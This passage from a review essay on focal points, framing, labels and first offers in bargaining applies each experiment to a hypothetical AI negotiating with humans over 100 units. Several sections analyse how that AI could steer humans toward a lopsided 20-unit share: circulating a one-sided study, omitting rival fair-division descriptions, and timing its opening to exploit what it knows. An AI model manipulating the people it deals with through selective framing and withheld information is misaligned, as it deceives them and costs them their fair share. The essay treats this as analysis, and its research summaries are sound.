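Bacharach and Stahl doubted that everyone reasons so well, and built a version in which some people don't think about their partner at all. Suppose that 40 per cent of these unthinking players sort the bottles by shape and then choose "hock" or "claret" with equal probability, while the others pick from all five bottles at random. The hock bottle gets 32 per cent of their choices and each of the four clarets gets 17 per cent. Anyone who notices the shapes and thinks one step ahead will then choose the hock bottle, and anyone who thinks two steps ahead has an even stronger reason to. Reasoning about the partner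 therefore amplifies a small bias in the unthinking players' choices.

Differences in payoff can lead a player to reject the distinctive option. Suppose there are three bottles, one hock and two clarets, and players who choose the same bottle each receive 0.51 if it is the hock and 1 if it is a claret. Fully rational players in Bacharach's theory still choose the hock, because a sure 0.51 beats an even chance of 1. But a player who can also tell the two clarets apart, and who expects an unthinking partner, should choose a claret unless she is at least 97 per cent sure that the partner sorts the bottles only by shape. How much payoff people will give up to follow a label therefore depends on what each assumes about the other's reasoning.

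Bacharach and Stahl note that sums of money demanded in a bargain can replace the bottles. The 51 possible human shares from 10 to 60 are then rather like the coloured bottles, because each differs from all the others and so none stands out just by being different. If both sides think only about the ratio of their conflict payoffs, 20 becomes the hock bottle, because it is the only share that fits the ratio. Both sides do better by matching on 20 than by picking numbers at random, which on average would succeed once in 51 attempts and gain each side about half a unit.

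If both sides also think about equality, 50 stands out as well. The two sides can't then use payoff dominance to choose between 20 and 50, because the AI prefers 20 and the humans prefer 50. Introducing a description adds a candidate without removing the existing ones. *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2013) extended the analysis of frames from pure coordination to any game that people play once, including games with conflicts of interest.

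### Deciding what to treat alike

Janssen (2006), in *On the Strategic Use of Focal Points in Bargaining Situations*, used symmetry to explain why a particular number looks right under one description and arbitrary under another. If swapping two bargainers' names would leave the problem unchanged, a solution that depends only on the problem must give them the same amount. This makes the equal split focal even for people who care nothing about fairness. Janssen used the idea to reinterpret experiments whose results others had attributed to fairness, and advised experimenters to look more systematically at the most common answer instead of the average. The average may be a number that nobody chose, for example if half the players ask for 50 and the rest ask for various amounts between 20 and 50.

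In the 100-unit example, the same requirement can produce all three of the obvious answers, depending on what the parties decide to treat alike. If each party counts equally, each gets 50. If their gains over conflict must be equal, each gets 25 more than it would by fighting, which leaves the humans with 35. If each unit that a side could secure by fighting counts as one claim, there are 50 claims worth 2 units each, so the humans get 20 for their 10 claims and the AI gets 80 for its 40. An AI that presents this last count can truthfully say that it treats every claim equally, even though the choice to count claims favours it.

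Janssen left the strategic effects of proposing a frame to later theorists, despite the paper's title. The models of frames explain what happens once the players have a description in mind, but they do not include a self-interested player who chooses which descriptions to supply.

### When one side sees more descriptions than the other

Charness and Sontuoso (2023), in *The Doors of Perception*, took a step in that direction by modelling players whose awareness changes before they choose. For example, a column might contain a turquoise diamond at the top, then a cyan diamond, then a turquoise pentagon. The cyan diamond stands out by colour and the pentagon by shape, while the turquoise diamond may stand out because it is at the top. In their model, a player considers only the features she is aware of, and chooses the object that stands out by the feature she thinks her partner most likely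 noticed. Becoming aware of another feature can change her best choice even though the objects and the prizes are the same.

They tested this on 108 students, who earned $1.25 each time they and an unseen partner chose the same object. Before choosing, half of the students answered three questions about how likely other people were to have noticed the colours, the shapes and the order. These students knew that their partners would not see the questions. Standard models assume that everybody is already aware of every feature, so the questions should give no information and change nothing. But the students who answered them chose the top object 50 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the others. Their choices also followed their beliefs, so that those who thought others had noticed colour were more likely to choose the odd colour.

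The questions made coordination worse. From the pattern of choices, Charness and Sontuoso calculated that two students who had not seen the questions would match 50.2 per cent of the time, but that one who had and one who had not would match only 44.6 per cent of the time. The rate was lower for the mixed pairs in all six sessions. The experiment shows that a question is enough to introduce a description, and that a description only one side has in mind can make coordination worse. It doesn't show that an interested party could steer people to an object of its choice, because these were games of pure common interest and the questions mentioned all three features at once.

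This affects how the AI should make 20 look obvious. If only the AI has thought of the proportional rule and the humans are going to write 50, it must write 50 too. Its richer frame gives it no advantage until it shares that frame with the humans, and it must do so openly, so that they know the AI expects them to have it in mind.

Suppose it does so, and both sides narrow the choice to 20 and 50. The humans gain 10 by matching at 20 and 40 by matching at 50, so they should write 20 only if they think the chance that the AI will write 20 is above 80 per cent. The AI gains 40 by matching at 20 and 10 by matching at 50, so it should write 20 if it thinks the chance that the humans will do so is above 20 per cent. This gives the AI no advantage in itself, because the payoffs are symmetric and the humans should write 50 if they think the chance that the AI will do so is above 20 per cent. The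 outcome depends on which side can make the other confident that it will write the number it prefers.

That confidence might arise if some negotiators behave like Bacharach and Stahl's unthinking players. If the AI circulates a study full of conflict ratios and expects at least one in four human negotiators to copy the ratio into the final answer without reflection, its best choice is to write 20. Humans who can follow this reasoning expect the AI to write 20, and if they are sure enough, they do the same. Each step requires the humans to be more than 80 per cent confident that the AI reasons this way, which is a demanding requirement for people who know who wrote the study. They could also start the opposite chain of reasoning by putting equal shares on the first page of their own document.

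Leaving out rival descriptions would be more effective. Humans who had only the proportional rule in mind would write 20 even if they thought there was only a small chance that the AI would too, because they would have no other number to aim at. The AI can't count on the humans forgetting equal shares, but equal gains over conflict, which would give them 35, is less familiar, and a study that omits it may keep them from considering it.

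## Laboratory experiments that moved focal points between people

Experimenters have tested how easily somebody can give other people a new focal point and how long it lasts once those people have money at stake, which the formal models do not settle. They kept the rules of a game fixed and changed the history, labels or advice that the players saw.

### Ten practice games

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, trained groups of students to start bargaining at four different divisions of the same stake. The students played a version of the Nash demand game for lottery tickets, each with a 1 per cent chance of winning $10. Player I could get up to 10 tickets in a game and player II up to 5, but everyone switched between the two roles.

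Each group of 12 students first played ten practice games against programmed opponents. The screen showed the opponents' latest claims, which moved step by step towards one of four solutions that theorists have proposed. The students then played 40 games against one another, with a new partner each time. The claims in the table are averages of the groups' median claims.

| Starting point | Rule behind it | Tickets for I and II | Claims in first real games | Claims in last games |
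|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | Both get the same | 4.1 and 4.1 | 4.8 and 3.8 | 6.7 and 3.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Shares follow the most that each could get | 6.8 and 3.4 | 6.5 and 3.3 | 7.6 and 3.2 |
| Nash | The product of the two gains is as large as possible | 8.4 and 2.9 | 8.0 and 3.0 | 8.3 and 3.0 |
| Utilitarian | The total is as large as possible | 9.9 and 2.1 | 9.0 and 2.3 | 8.5 and 2.8 |

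The training worked at first. When real play began, people in role II claimed about 64 per cent more in the equal-gains groups than in the utilitarian groups, although the rules and payoffs were identical. The utilitarian point was the hardest to establish. In those groups, claims by people in role I fell from 9.7 to 9.0 as soon as they stopped playing against programmed opponents.

Over the next 40 games, the groups moved away from both the equal-gains and the utilitarian points because of how much one player had to give up for the other to gain. Binmore and colleagues had blurred the limit on what a pair could claim, so two claims slightly over it still had some chance of success. A player could therefore ask for a little more at a small risk.

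At the equal-gains point, player I could get 10 per cent more if player II gave up less than 3 per cent, but for player II to get 10 per cent more, player I had to give up almost half. Asking for more was therefore much safer for player I. Against the programmed opponents' final claims, player I did best by claiming about 4.6 tickets instead of 4.1, and player II did best by claiming about 4.0. As players in role I raised their claims, players in role II did better by lowering theirs slightly, and the process repeated.

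At the utilitarian point, by contrast, player II had reason to push for more, because player II could gain 10 per cent if player I gave up 4 per cent, and player I was already close to the maximum. At the Nash point, neither player could gain 10 per cent without the other losing more than 10 per cent, so neither had much reason to push.

The claims stopped moving once players had almost nothing to gain by changing them further. A player could typically gain about 5 cents by departing from the median claim in the first real games, but only about a third of a cent in the last ones. The game had 12 exact equilibria, in which player I claimed between 6.3 and 9.3 tickets, and the groups tended to settle close to one of them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky point lies inside that range, so we can't tell from its groups' modest drift whether it would have held by itself.

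The training still had some effect at the end. The five groups that began at equal gains ended with median claims for player I of 6.35 to 7.2, while the five that began at the utilitarian point ended with medians of 7.85 to 9.3. A party that chooses the starting point may therefore keep part of its advantage even after bargainers move away from that point.

The same reasoning applies to the AI and the humans dividing 100 units. Suppose they bargain repeatedly, can change their claims by small amounts, and are unsure exactly how much the other will tolerate. At a human share of 20, the humans gain 10 units over conflict and the AI gains 40. An extra unit would raise the humans' gain by 10 per cent, while an extra unit for the AI would raise its gain by only 2.5 per cent, so the humans have more reason to risk asking for one. The two sides have equal reason to ask for more at a human share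 of 35, where each gains 25. A focal point at 20 would therefore tend to drift in the humans' favour, and one at 50 in the AI's. This drift does not happen when the two sides must write exactly the same number.

After the last game, Binmore and colleagues asked the students what would be a fair amount for each player. In groups where player I's final claims were one ticket higher, the median answer for player I was also about one ticket higher. Individual answers varied much more, and a player's own last claim explained only 14 per cent of the variation. Only 89 of the 252 students thought that people ought to "play fair" in such a situation, while the rest thought it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power one has.

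Fairness judgments therefore did little to keep groups at the equal-gains point, and may instead have adjusted to what the groups had got used to. But everyone played both roles, so no one was always on the losing side, which may have made an unequal division easier to accept. The screen also showed all possible partners' latest claims, and in most sessions it indicated how well each possible claim would do against them. Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged players to adjust their claims. Five more groups started at equal gains without the indicator and drifted at least as far.

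### Labels that give one player more

A label can create an expectation more simply than ten practice games, but it has to work on people who have no experience of one another. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked pairs to choose between options called X and Y and paid them only if they matched. In their survey, Isoni and colleagues report that when every match paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64 per cent of the time. When one player's payoff from X and the other player's payoff from Y were raised to $5.10, the matching rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins.

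With an extra 10 cents at stake, the players who would have gained from X chose it less often than their partners did, so the money didn't simply make people greedy. One explanation is that many players gave way because they expected their partners to go for the extra money, and so both gave way at once. When the extra payment was $1 or $5, most people on both sides chose the option that paid them more, and pairs matched 46 or 47 per cent of the time. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tripled the payoffs in similar games and found that more players followed the label when their interests coincided, but not when they conflicted.

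Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui (2013) had more success with a different kind of cue. Two players saw a square grid with a base for each of them and two discs worth money. Each player privately claimed discs. If they claimed any of the same discs, both got nothing; otherwise, each kept the discs they had claimed. In some games, each base had one disc close to it, while in others both discs were equally far from both bases. A disc's position did not affect its value. The table gives the players' expected joint earnings as a share of the money available.

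| Values of the two discs | One disc close to each base | Both discs equally far from both bases |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Closeness helped a great deal when the discs were equally valuable and still helped when one was worth 6 and the other 5. It made almost no difference when they were worth 10 and 1. Someone closer to the disc worth 1 has little to lose by trying for the other.

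Three differences between the two experiments help to explain their results. Closeness was a stronger cue than the letter X: in a later bargaining-table experiment with equal values, 91 per cent of those who claimed one disc took the closer one, compared with the 76 per cent who chose X. Closeness also connects an object to a person, as ownership does, whereas X favours a player only because the experimenter has attached a larger payoff to it. Players at the bargaining table also claim things, so they may treat the task as a division of property instead of a guessing game. The two designs differ in all these features at once, so we don't know how much each contributed.

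Conflict over which outcome to choose also seems to reduce agreement more than inequality within an outcome does. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng tested this with their "pizza night game", in which both equilibria gave the same player the larger amount, so the other had no better equilibrium to hold out for. Players agreed more often than in games where each equilibrium favoured a different side, even when one got 17 and the other only 4. They still agreed less often than when everybody got the same. A party that wants people to accept an unequal division may therefore do better by keeping divisions that favour the other side out of view than by making its own seem less unequal.

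Labels also affect different people differently. Jackson and Xing (2014) gave players in the United States and India a choice of three colours, two of which led to unequal payoffs. Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal option, while Americans responded more strongly to a prompt towards the equal one. Sitzia and Zheng (2019) found that teams of two followed labels more often than individuals did, especially when the payoff differences were small. This is relevant to negotiations between delegations.

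Even how the payoffs are described can weaken a label. Poulsen and Saral (2018), in *Coordination and focality under gain-loss framing*, asked pairs to match on A or B, with £15 each for a match. When the instructions described this as a gain, 98 per cent chose A. In another version, players received a £30 voucher and would lose £15 of it if they matched or all of it if they didn't. The final payoffs were the same, but only 85 per cent chose A, and the expected matching rate fell from 96 to 74 per cent. With payoffs a third as large, the difference was too small to be reliable. Poulsen and Saral had expected talk of losses to strengthen the focal point. The data on gains came from an earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If the result holds more widely, though, a negotiator who dwells on what both sides would lose without a deal may make the other side less confident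 about which division to settle on.

### Hiding the payoffs

In most of these experiments, both players knew exactly who would gain from each outcome, which real bargainers often don't know. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, suspected that this knowledge makes laboratory games exaggerate conflict, and expected labels to work better if players knew less. They recruited 118 students for a version of the bargaining table in which a disc could be worth different amounts to the two players.

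| What players knew | Discs worth £10 and £11 | Discs worth £5 and £16 |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' payoffs, with interests in conflict | 58% | 52% |
| Only their own payoffs | 52% | 51% |
| Neither player's payoffs | 64% | 62% |

Each percentage is the chance that two players picked at random would not claim the same disc when each had one disc close to them. When both discs were worth £10 to everyone, that chance was 80 per cent.

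Hiding only the other player's payoffs did not help players coordinate. Each player knew which disc was worth more to her and found this hard to ignore, even though it was useless for coordination because her partner did not know it. When the values were £5 and £16, 82 per cent of those who claimed one disc took the more valuable one. Hiding all payoffs helped somewhat, but players still knew their interests might conflict, and they used closeness less reliably than when they knew their interests coincided.

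This limits what a stronger party can achieve by keeping its own gains secret. If the humans know that they would rather have 50 units than 20, they will be drawn to 50 even if they don't know what the AI would get. The AI would also have to leave them unsure of what each division is worth to them.

A label can also attract people to an outcome that is worse for everyone. In one game, both players knew they would each earn £11 by taking the far disc and £10 by taking the close one. Of those who claimed one disc, 28 per cent took the close one. The expected rate of coordination was 56 per cent, compared with 66 per cent when neither disc was close to either player. When the alternatives were worth £5 and £16, only 15 per cent took the close disc, and the drop in coordination was too small to distinguish from chance.

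### What survives when people can answer

When Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui (2014) let players see each other's claims and change their own for 90 seconds, position mattered less than it had in the silent games. According to the survey by Isoni and colleagues, the players rarely left any discs unclaimed and, subject to that, tried to divide them as equally as possible. Closeness affected who got the larger share only if the players could reach the most equal division in more than one way.

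The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling’s focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes one game in which the more valuable discs lay closer to the left-hand player. Over 72 matches, left-hand players earned 10 per cent more on average than right-hand players. In many of the experiment's matches, both players claimed the most valuable disc until one gave way just before time ran out. Schelling had argued that talks with a fixed deadline end in a silent choice, so what is obvious to people who cannot talk should also matter when they can. The result partly supports this argument, but the effect was small and appeared where the discs did not allow an equal split. A resource that can be divided into 100 units does allow one, which leaves less for such a cue to settle.

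Equality can be described in more than one way, and experimenters had more influence over which description bargainers used. In experiments by Alvin Roth and his colleagues, pairs bargained openly over 100 lottery tickets, with a different cash prize for each player. Suppose one player would win $20 and the other $5. Splitting the tickets equally gives them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while giving 20 tickets to the first and 80 to the second gives each expected winnings of $4. Roth and Murnighan (1982) found that pairs tended towards an equal split of the tickets when the player with the smaller prize did not know both prizes, and moved towards equal expected winnings when that player did. In another version, the players knew the prizes only as numbers of chips, and they tended to equalise their expected winnings in chips.

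These experiments come close to what an AI would do by preparing the only background study. Although the players could talk, they still judged whether a division was equal by the units they were shown. But the researchers had to withhold information about the payoffs from the player who would have benefited from it. Once that player knew both prizes, an equal split of the tickets lost much of its appeal.

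Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1992) tested whether an irrelevant cue would draw players away from an equal split. They dealt each of two players four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and no other set was worth anything, so the players had to pool their cards and divide the money. Each player then silently named a demand. When both held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, about half of the players in each position still demanded £5. A third of those with one ace demanded £2.50, in proportion to their aces, but only 12 per cent of those with three demanded the matching £7.50. Another 24 per cent of those with three aces demanded £6, perhaps as a compromise.

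The card deal thus led more people to concede than to take advantage. When a player with one ace asked for £2.50 and their partner asked for £5, £2.50 went unclaimed. A cue like this can lead the other side to claim less without producing the division it points to.

### Recommendations and resentment

A recommendation tells both players what to do, so they don't need to notice anything themselves. It works well if following it is good for everyone. In *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, pairs could choose a safe option or a riskier one that paid both players more if both chose it. Most pairs failed to coordinate on the better outcome by themselves, but a majority always did so when the experimenter assigned it to them. Advice that leads away from the best outcome is less effective. Up to half of the players followed such advice in earlier experiments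 reported in van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio's *Credible assignments in coordination games* (1992) and Brandts and Macleod's *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play*.

A stronger party's recommendation would usually favour one side. Schelling remarked that the white line down the middle of a road acts as a mediator, and that it could be well off centre before the disadvantaged drivers gained anything by ignoring it. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, measured how unequal the payoffs from a recommendation could be before players stopped following it. They had 288 participants in Istanbul, most of them undergraduates, play games in which two players earned money only if they chose different actions. Action A paid more than action B. A computer recommended A to one player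 and B to the other, choosing at random who got A, and both players knew this.

| Payoff to favoured player (lira) | Payoff to other player (lira) | How often the other player followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 84% |
| 13 | 7 | 79% |
| 10 | 4 | 67% |
| 7 | 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 1 | 47% |
| 13 | 1 | 41% |

Favoured players followed their recommendations about nine times in ten in every game. In the last three rows, unfavoured players stood to lose only 1 lira by refusing theirs. Their compliance fell from 58 to 41 per cent as the favoured player's payoff rose from 7 to 13, although their own payoff from following stayed the same. This happened even though both players had an equal chance of being favoured.

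Anbarcı and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of getting less than others. Let *M* be the favoured player's payoff and *n* the other player's, and suppose that each unit of the gap between them feels to the other player like losing *α* units. Following the recommendation is then worth *n* − *α*(*M* − *n*) to the other player, while refusing is worth nothing if the favoured player plays A. The other player therefore follows it only if *α* is at most *n*/(*M* − *n*). This limit is 7/3 when the payoffs are 10 and 7, and 1/12 when they are 13 and 1.

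In the 100-unit example, a human share of 20 leaves the humans 60 units behind the AI, and conflict leaves them 30 behind. Accepting is worth 20 − 60*α* and conflict is worth 10 − 30*α*, so they accept only if *α* is at most 1/3. Fehr and Schmidt, cited by Anbarcı and colleagues, estimate that about 40 per cent of people have an *α* above 1/2. These people would prefer conflict. At a share of 35, the humans are 30 units behind whether they accept or fight, so their dislike of inequality gives them no reason to refuse. People who turn down a few lira might behave differently if the alternative were a real conflict, and they might not compare themselves with an AI as they do with another student. But the calculation illustrates how an outcome can be inside the bargaining range in material terms and still be outside it for people who care about relative shares.

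Players sometimes seem to refuse a recommendation because they doubt that their partner will comply, rather than out of resentment. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) found that players were reluctant to follow certain recommendations from a computer. The reluctance disappeared when they played against robots that always followed theirs, even if another person received the robot's earnings. Anbarcı and colleagues also found that players were more likely to follow a recommendation if doing so would have paid off in the previous round. A party that wants its suggestion accepted therefore has to make people expect others to follow it, and a few early refusals can undo that expectation.

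### An invented precedent against a binding offer

Participants in these games could usually do little but follow a cue or ignore it. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, let people argue over rival focal points and then gave one side a way to commit itself. Pairs of students played department heads who had to divide a salary budget, and a general-knowledge quiz determined which of them was the high performer and which the low performer. The instructions said the company had previously given 75 per cent to the high performer and 25 per cent to the low performer. High performers could appeal to this precedent, and low performers to an equal split.

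In the basic version, the pairs had ten minutes to exchange offers and written messages, and would get nothing if they failed to agree. High performers obtained 55 per cent on average. In a second version, high performers could end the talks at any time by making a final offer that their partner had to accept or reject, and their average rose to 60 per cent. In a third version, they made a single offer without discussion. They obtained 64 per cent when the offer was accepted, but after counting rejections they earned no more than in the second version.

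The two focal points set the limits of the bargaining, and nearly all settlements gave the high performer between 50 and 75 per cent. High performers who made the opening offer asked for about 72 per cent on average, while low performers who opened offered them 46 per cent. Letting the high performer make a binding final offer barely changed these opening offers or either side's view of what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. High performers thought they deserved about two-thirds, while low performers put the figure below 60 per cent.

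The power to commit affected how low performers replied to opening offers. On average, they proposed 45 per cent for the high performer in the basic version and 54 per cent when a final offer was possible. Only 3 of the 29 high performers who had the option used it, but knowing it was available was enough to make many of their partners concede more.

The precedent affected settlements much less than the range of openings suggests. With talk alone, the average settlement moved a fifth of the way from an equal split to the precedent's 75 per cent. The same fraction in the 100-unit example would lower the humans' share from 50 to 44, still far above the AI's target of 20. The quiz may explain part of even this small effect, since high performers could say that they had earned more. Gächter and Riedl (2006) offer better evidence that the precedent itself matters, because settlements shifted when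 they changed the unequal focal point in a similar experiment.

### Who controlled the cue

In these experiments, the researchers programmed the practice opponents, placed the discs, invented the company's history and wrote the recommendations, and they had nothing to gain from any particular division. So the players had little reason to suspect that someone had chosen a cue to exploit them. They might have reacted differently to discs they knew their opponent had arranged, especially since many refused an unequal recommendation even from a computer that had picked the winner at random.

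An experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1993) comes closest to the case of a self-interested player who supplies the cue. Two players earned money only if they coordinated on one of two outcomes. One outcome gave the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other reversed these payoffs. Without a cue, pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 62 per cent when the first player chose first, even though the second could not see the choice. It reached 96 per cent when the first player could send a non-binding message announcing an intended choice.

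The order of moves made one player stand out without giving that player any new power, and this alone more than tripled the rate. The message raised the rate even further, and it came from a player who stood to gain 400 points if the other believed it. But the experimenters had decided who could send a message, and the second player could not send a different proposal.

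## Experiments on first offers

Ordinary negotiators can respond to a first offer with a counteroffer, which the second player in Cooper and colleagues' experiment could not do. Researchers have studied since the 1960s whether making the first offer is still an advantage. It usually is if the offer is ambitious, but a focal point is only one possible explanation.

### Three ways an opening number can work

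Suppose a buyer plans to offer $6,000 for a used car, but the owner asks for $9,000 first, and she offers $7,000 instead. The owner's price has acted as an anchor, a number stated early that pulls later estimates and offers towards it.

The $9,000 price may have biased the buyer's estimate of what the car is worth. She may have started from that figure and worked downwards, stopping at the first one that seemed plausible. Or the high price may have made her think of features that would justify it, which psychologists call selective accessibility. In HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, the psychologist Adam Galinsky gives the example of estate agents who saw a high list price and then focused on a house's spacious rooms and new roof, neglecting its small yard and old furnace.

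The buyer may also have used the number to estimate the owner's reservation price, the lowest price he would take. An owner who asks for $9,000 may already have an offer of $8,000, so the buyer raises her guess.

Or the buyer and owner may have used the number to coordinate. Even if the buyer knows exactly what the car is worth and how little the owner would take, she may move towards $9,000 because she expects him to hold out near it and thinks he expects her to give way. This explanation best fits the players who followed Schelling's blocked suggestion of the letter R, since they already knew what every letter would pay them.

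An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by changing what the two people know. The table shows whether the number would still affect the buyer's offer under each explanation.

| Change to the negotiation | Biased estimate | Information about the owner | Place to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people watch a dice roll choose the number | Yes | No | Yes |
| The buyer knows the car's value and both reservation prices | No | No | Yes |
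| The buyer secretly sees the owner's planned number, which he never announces | Yes | Yes | No |

General research on anchoring comes closest to the dice test. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports an average *g* of 0.825 across 2,601 effect sizes, where *g* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect remained large after a correction for publication bias, but was weaker or absent when the number was random or when participants had incentives. People therefore seem to follow an anchor partly because they take it for a hint. But these studies test judgments, often made with nobody to coordinate with, so they can't show how a random number would affect two bargainers who had both seen it.

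### Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments

The best-known evidence on bargaining comes from Galinsky and Mussweiler's *First offers as anchors* (2001), which reports three experiments in which pairs negotiated a price, some face to face and others by e-mail. Whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better deal. Oesch and Galinsky's *First offers in negotiations* reports that the first offer explained more than half of the variation in the prices that experienced managers agreed on.

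Galinsky and Mussweiler also tested ways for the recipient to resist. Each experiment compared two groups who were thinking about different things when they received the offer. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect sizes below for their meta-analysis, *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*.

| Comparison group thought about | Advantage of going first | Other group thought about | Advantage of going first |
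|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1.25 | The opponent's alternatives | 0.28 |
| The opponent's target | 1.47 | The opponent's reservation price | 0.48 |
| Their own alternatives | 1.09 | Their own target | 0.28 |

The remedies removed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the opener's advantage. Their effect depended on what people thought about, since thinking about the opponent's hopes or one's own fallback left the advantage in place. In the last two experiments, the remedies also reduced the correlation between the opening number and the final price from about 0.8 to between 0.3 and 0.4.

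The data cannot support Galinsky and Mussweiler's conclusion that these remedies eliminated the effect. Each group had only 16 to 20 pairs, too few to distinguish a remaining advantage of 0.3 or 0.5 from no advantage, or from a fairly large one.

The results also fit more than one explanation. A buyer who thinks about the seller's reservation price corrects her estimate of how low the seller can go, which would help whether the opening number had biased her judgment or misinformed her. But thinking about her own target gives her no new information about the seller. It may remind her of reasons for a low price, as the theory of selective accessibility predicts, but it also gives her a specific number to set against his, which she would need if the problem were one of coordination.

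### The evidence from 90 studies

Petrowsky and colleagues combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. On average, going first improved the opener's deal with an effect size of 0.42, which they translate as a benefit in about 60 negotiations out of 100. But researchers are more likely to publish positive results, and the correction methods that produced an estimate put the effect between −0.13 and 0.32. Going first may therefore help little in itself.

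Some of the doubt comes from larger samples than Galinsky and Mussweiler's. The meta-analysis includes ten rounds of bargaining from Cotter and Henley (2008), each with a sample of more than 300. The opener had a small advantage of 0.24 in the first round and did slightly worse than the other side in all nine later rounds. Participants may have learned how to respond, but these figures alone don't show why the advantage disappeared.

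The size of the first offer matters more. Ambitious first offers produced better deals than moderate ones by an average of 1.14, or 0.32 to 0.56 in the corrected estimates. They also led to more failed talks and less satisfied recipients. Both of these effects were about 0.4 and showed little sign of publication bias. First offers and final deals were less strongly correlated when people negotiated over several issues that they could trade against one another. Because 366 of the 374 effects come from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, these averages are not a safe guide to how professionals behave.

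Only 11 of the 90 studies measured any psychological mechanism, so Petrowsky and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 1,052 Americans acted as buyers of a pharmaceutical plant who could pay up to $25 million. A scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million and rejected up to four counteroffers below that price. Buyers who faced a higher opening offered more and expected the talks to fail more often. Part of the difference in offers is trivial, because a buyer who hears a price of $21 million has no reason to offer more than that.

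The buyers' answers to a later questionnaire did not fit the usual account of anchoring. Those who had received a higher opening price said they had thought less about the plant's good points, whereas selective accessibility predicts they would think about them more. They were also less likely to say it had felt wrong to move far from the seller's number. The second experiment, with 1,069 people and a more complicated sale of a café, gave the same two results. Petrowsky and colleagues suspect that people cannot report these processes accurately, and that anger at an outrageous price may have kept buyers from thinking about the plant's merits.

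A higher opening made the seller seem more powerful, and in the plant sale, buyers who saw the seller as more powerful made higher offers. Of the variation in final counteroffers that the measured mechanisms could explain, perceived power accounted for 44 per cent. This supports the information account, since a powerful seller presumably has other buyers. It also fits the coordination account, because a buyer who thinks the seller is in a strong position will expect him to hold out. The questionnaire covered eight mechanisms but did not ask buyers what they thought the seller expected of them, so it could not test coordination.

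### When opening first backfires

An ambitious first offer can end the talks. In both of Petrowsky and colleagues' experiments, anger was the most important reason buyers expected no deal, ahead of how unpleasant they found the seller. Buyers' thoughts about their own financial limits hardly mattered. So even an opener who knows the other side's reservation price exactly can lose the deal by angering someone who would have gained from it.

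Published research may also lead openers to underestimate this danger. In the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School notes that some studies left failed talks out of their results, and that volunteers in a simulation may be keener to agree than people with real alternatives. *Winning a battle but losing the war* warns that even if an opener gets a deal, a reputation for extreme openings can lead future counterparts to bargain harder.

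Openers also lose when their offer reveals a preference that the other side shares. Suppose a job candidate and a recruiter both want the candidate to work in Hamburg. If the candidate opens by asking for Hamburg, the recruiter can pretend to be making a concession and demand a lower salary in return. Loschelder and colleagues (2014), in *The First-Mover Disadvantage*, found that openers did worse than recipients when their offers revealed such shared preferences, but kept the usual advantage when the offer concerned only issues on which the two sides were opposed.

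Openers also lost their advantage when they revealed to self-interested recipients which issues mattered most to them. In one experiment from *The Information-Anchoring Model of First Offers*, also by Loschelder and colleagues, this turned an opener's advantage of 0.86 into a disadvantage of 0.70. Cooperative recipients did not exploit the information, and openers who faced them kept a large advantage. Each group had fewer than 20 cases, so the exact figures mean little, but the reversal appeared in all three experiments.

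A poorly informed opener can also ask for too little. If the owner of the used car doesn't know the model is rare, he may ask for $9,000 when the buyer would have started at $12,000. In *When your anchor sinks your boat*, Maaravi and Levy (2017) found that when one side is fully informed and the other is not, each does better by moving second. The informed side may receive a better offer than it would have dared to make, while the uninformed side can learn from the other's offer.

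An AI that knows more than its human counterpart may therefore prefer to let the humans open. In the 100-unit example, humans who don't know how costly conflict would be for the AI might ask for only 30, so the AI would lose by offering them 35 before they spoke. But if they are likely to open by proposing equal shares, the AI has reason to offer them 20 first. An AI that can predict the humans' opening can decide whether to go first, while the humans have to guess.

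The side with the worse fallback can sometimes do better by making the first offer than by waiting. Columbia Business School's *Surprising secret behind negotiating win* describes research in which negotiators with little power made up for it this way. Oesch and Galinsky report that people with poor alternatives are less likely to make the first offer, so those who most need this advantage tend to leave it to the other side.

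### The case for yielding

Most of this research treats yielding to an anchor as a mistake. Starting from Schelling's theory, the essay *anchoring for coordination* argues that yielding can be useful, because an opening number can settle what each side expects the other to accept. A buyer who gives way to a merchant's high price loses the better deal she might have had, but she still gets something she was willing to buy at that price, since she would otherwise have walked away. People who never responded to anchors would miss many agreements that would benefit them. The essay accepts that yielding gives others a reason to manipulate anchors, and so gives recipients a reason to resist, but argues that a sensible recipient would not become completely immune.

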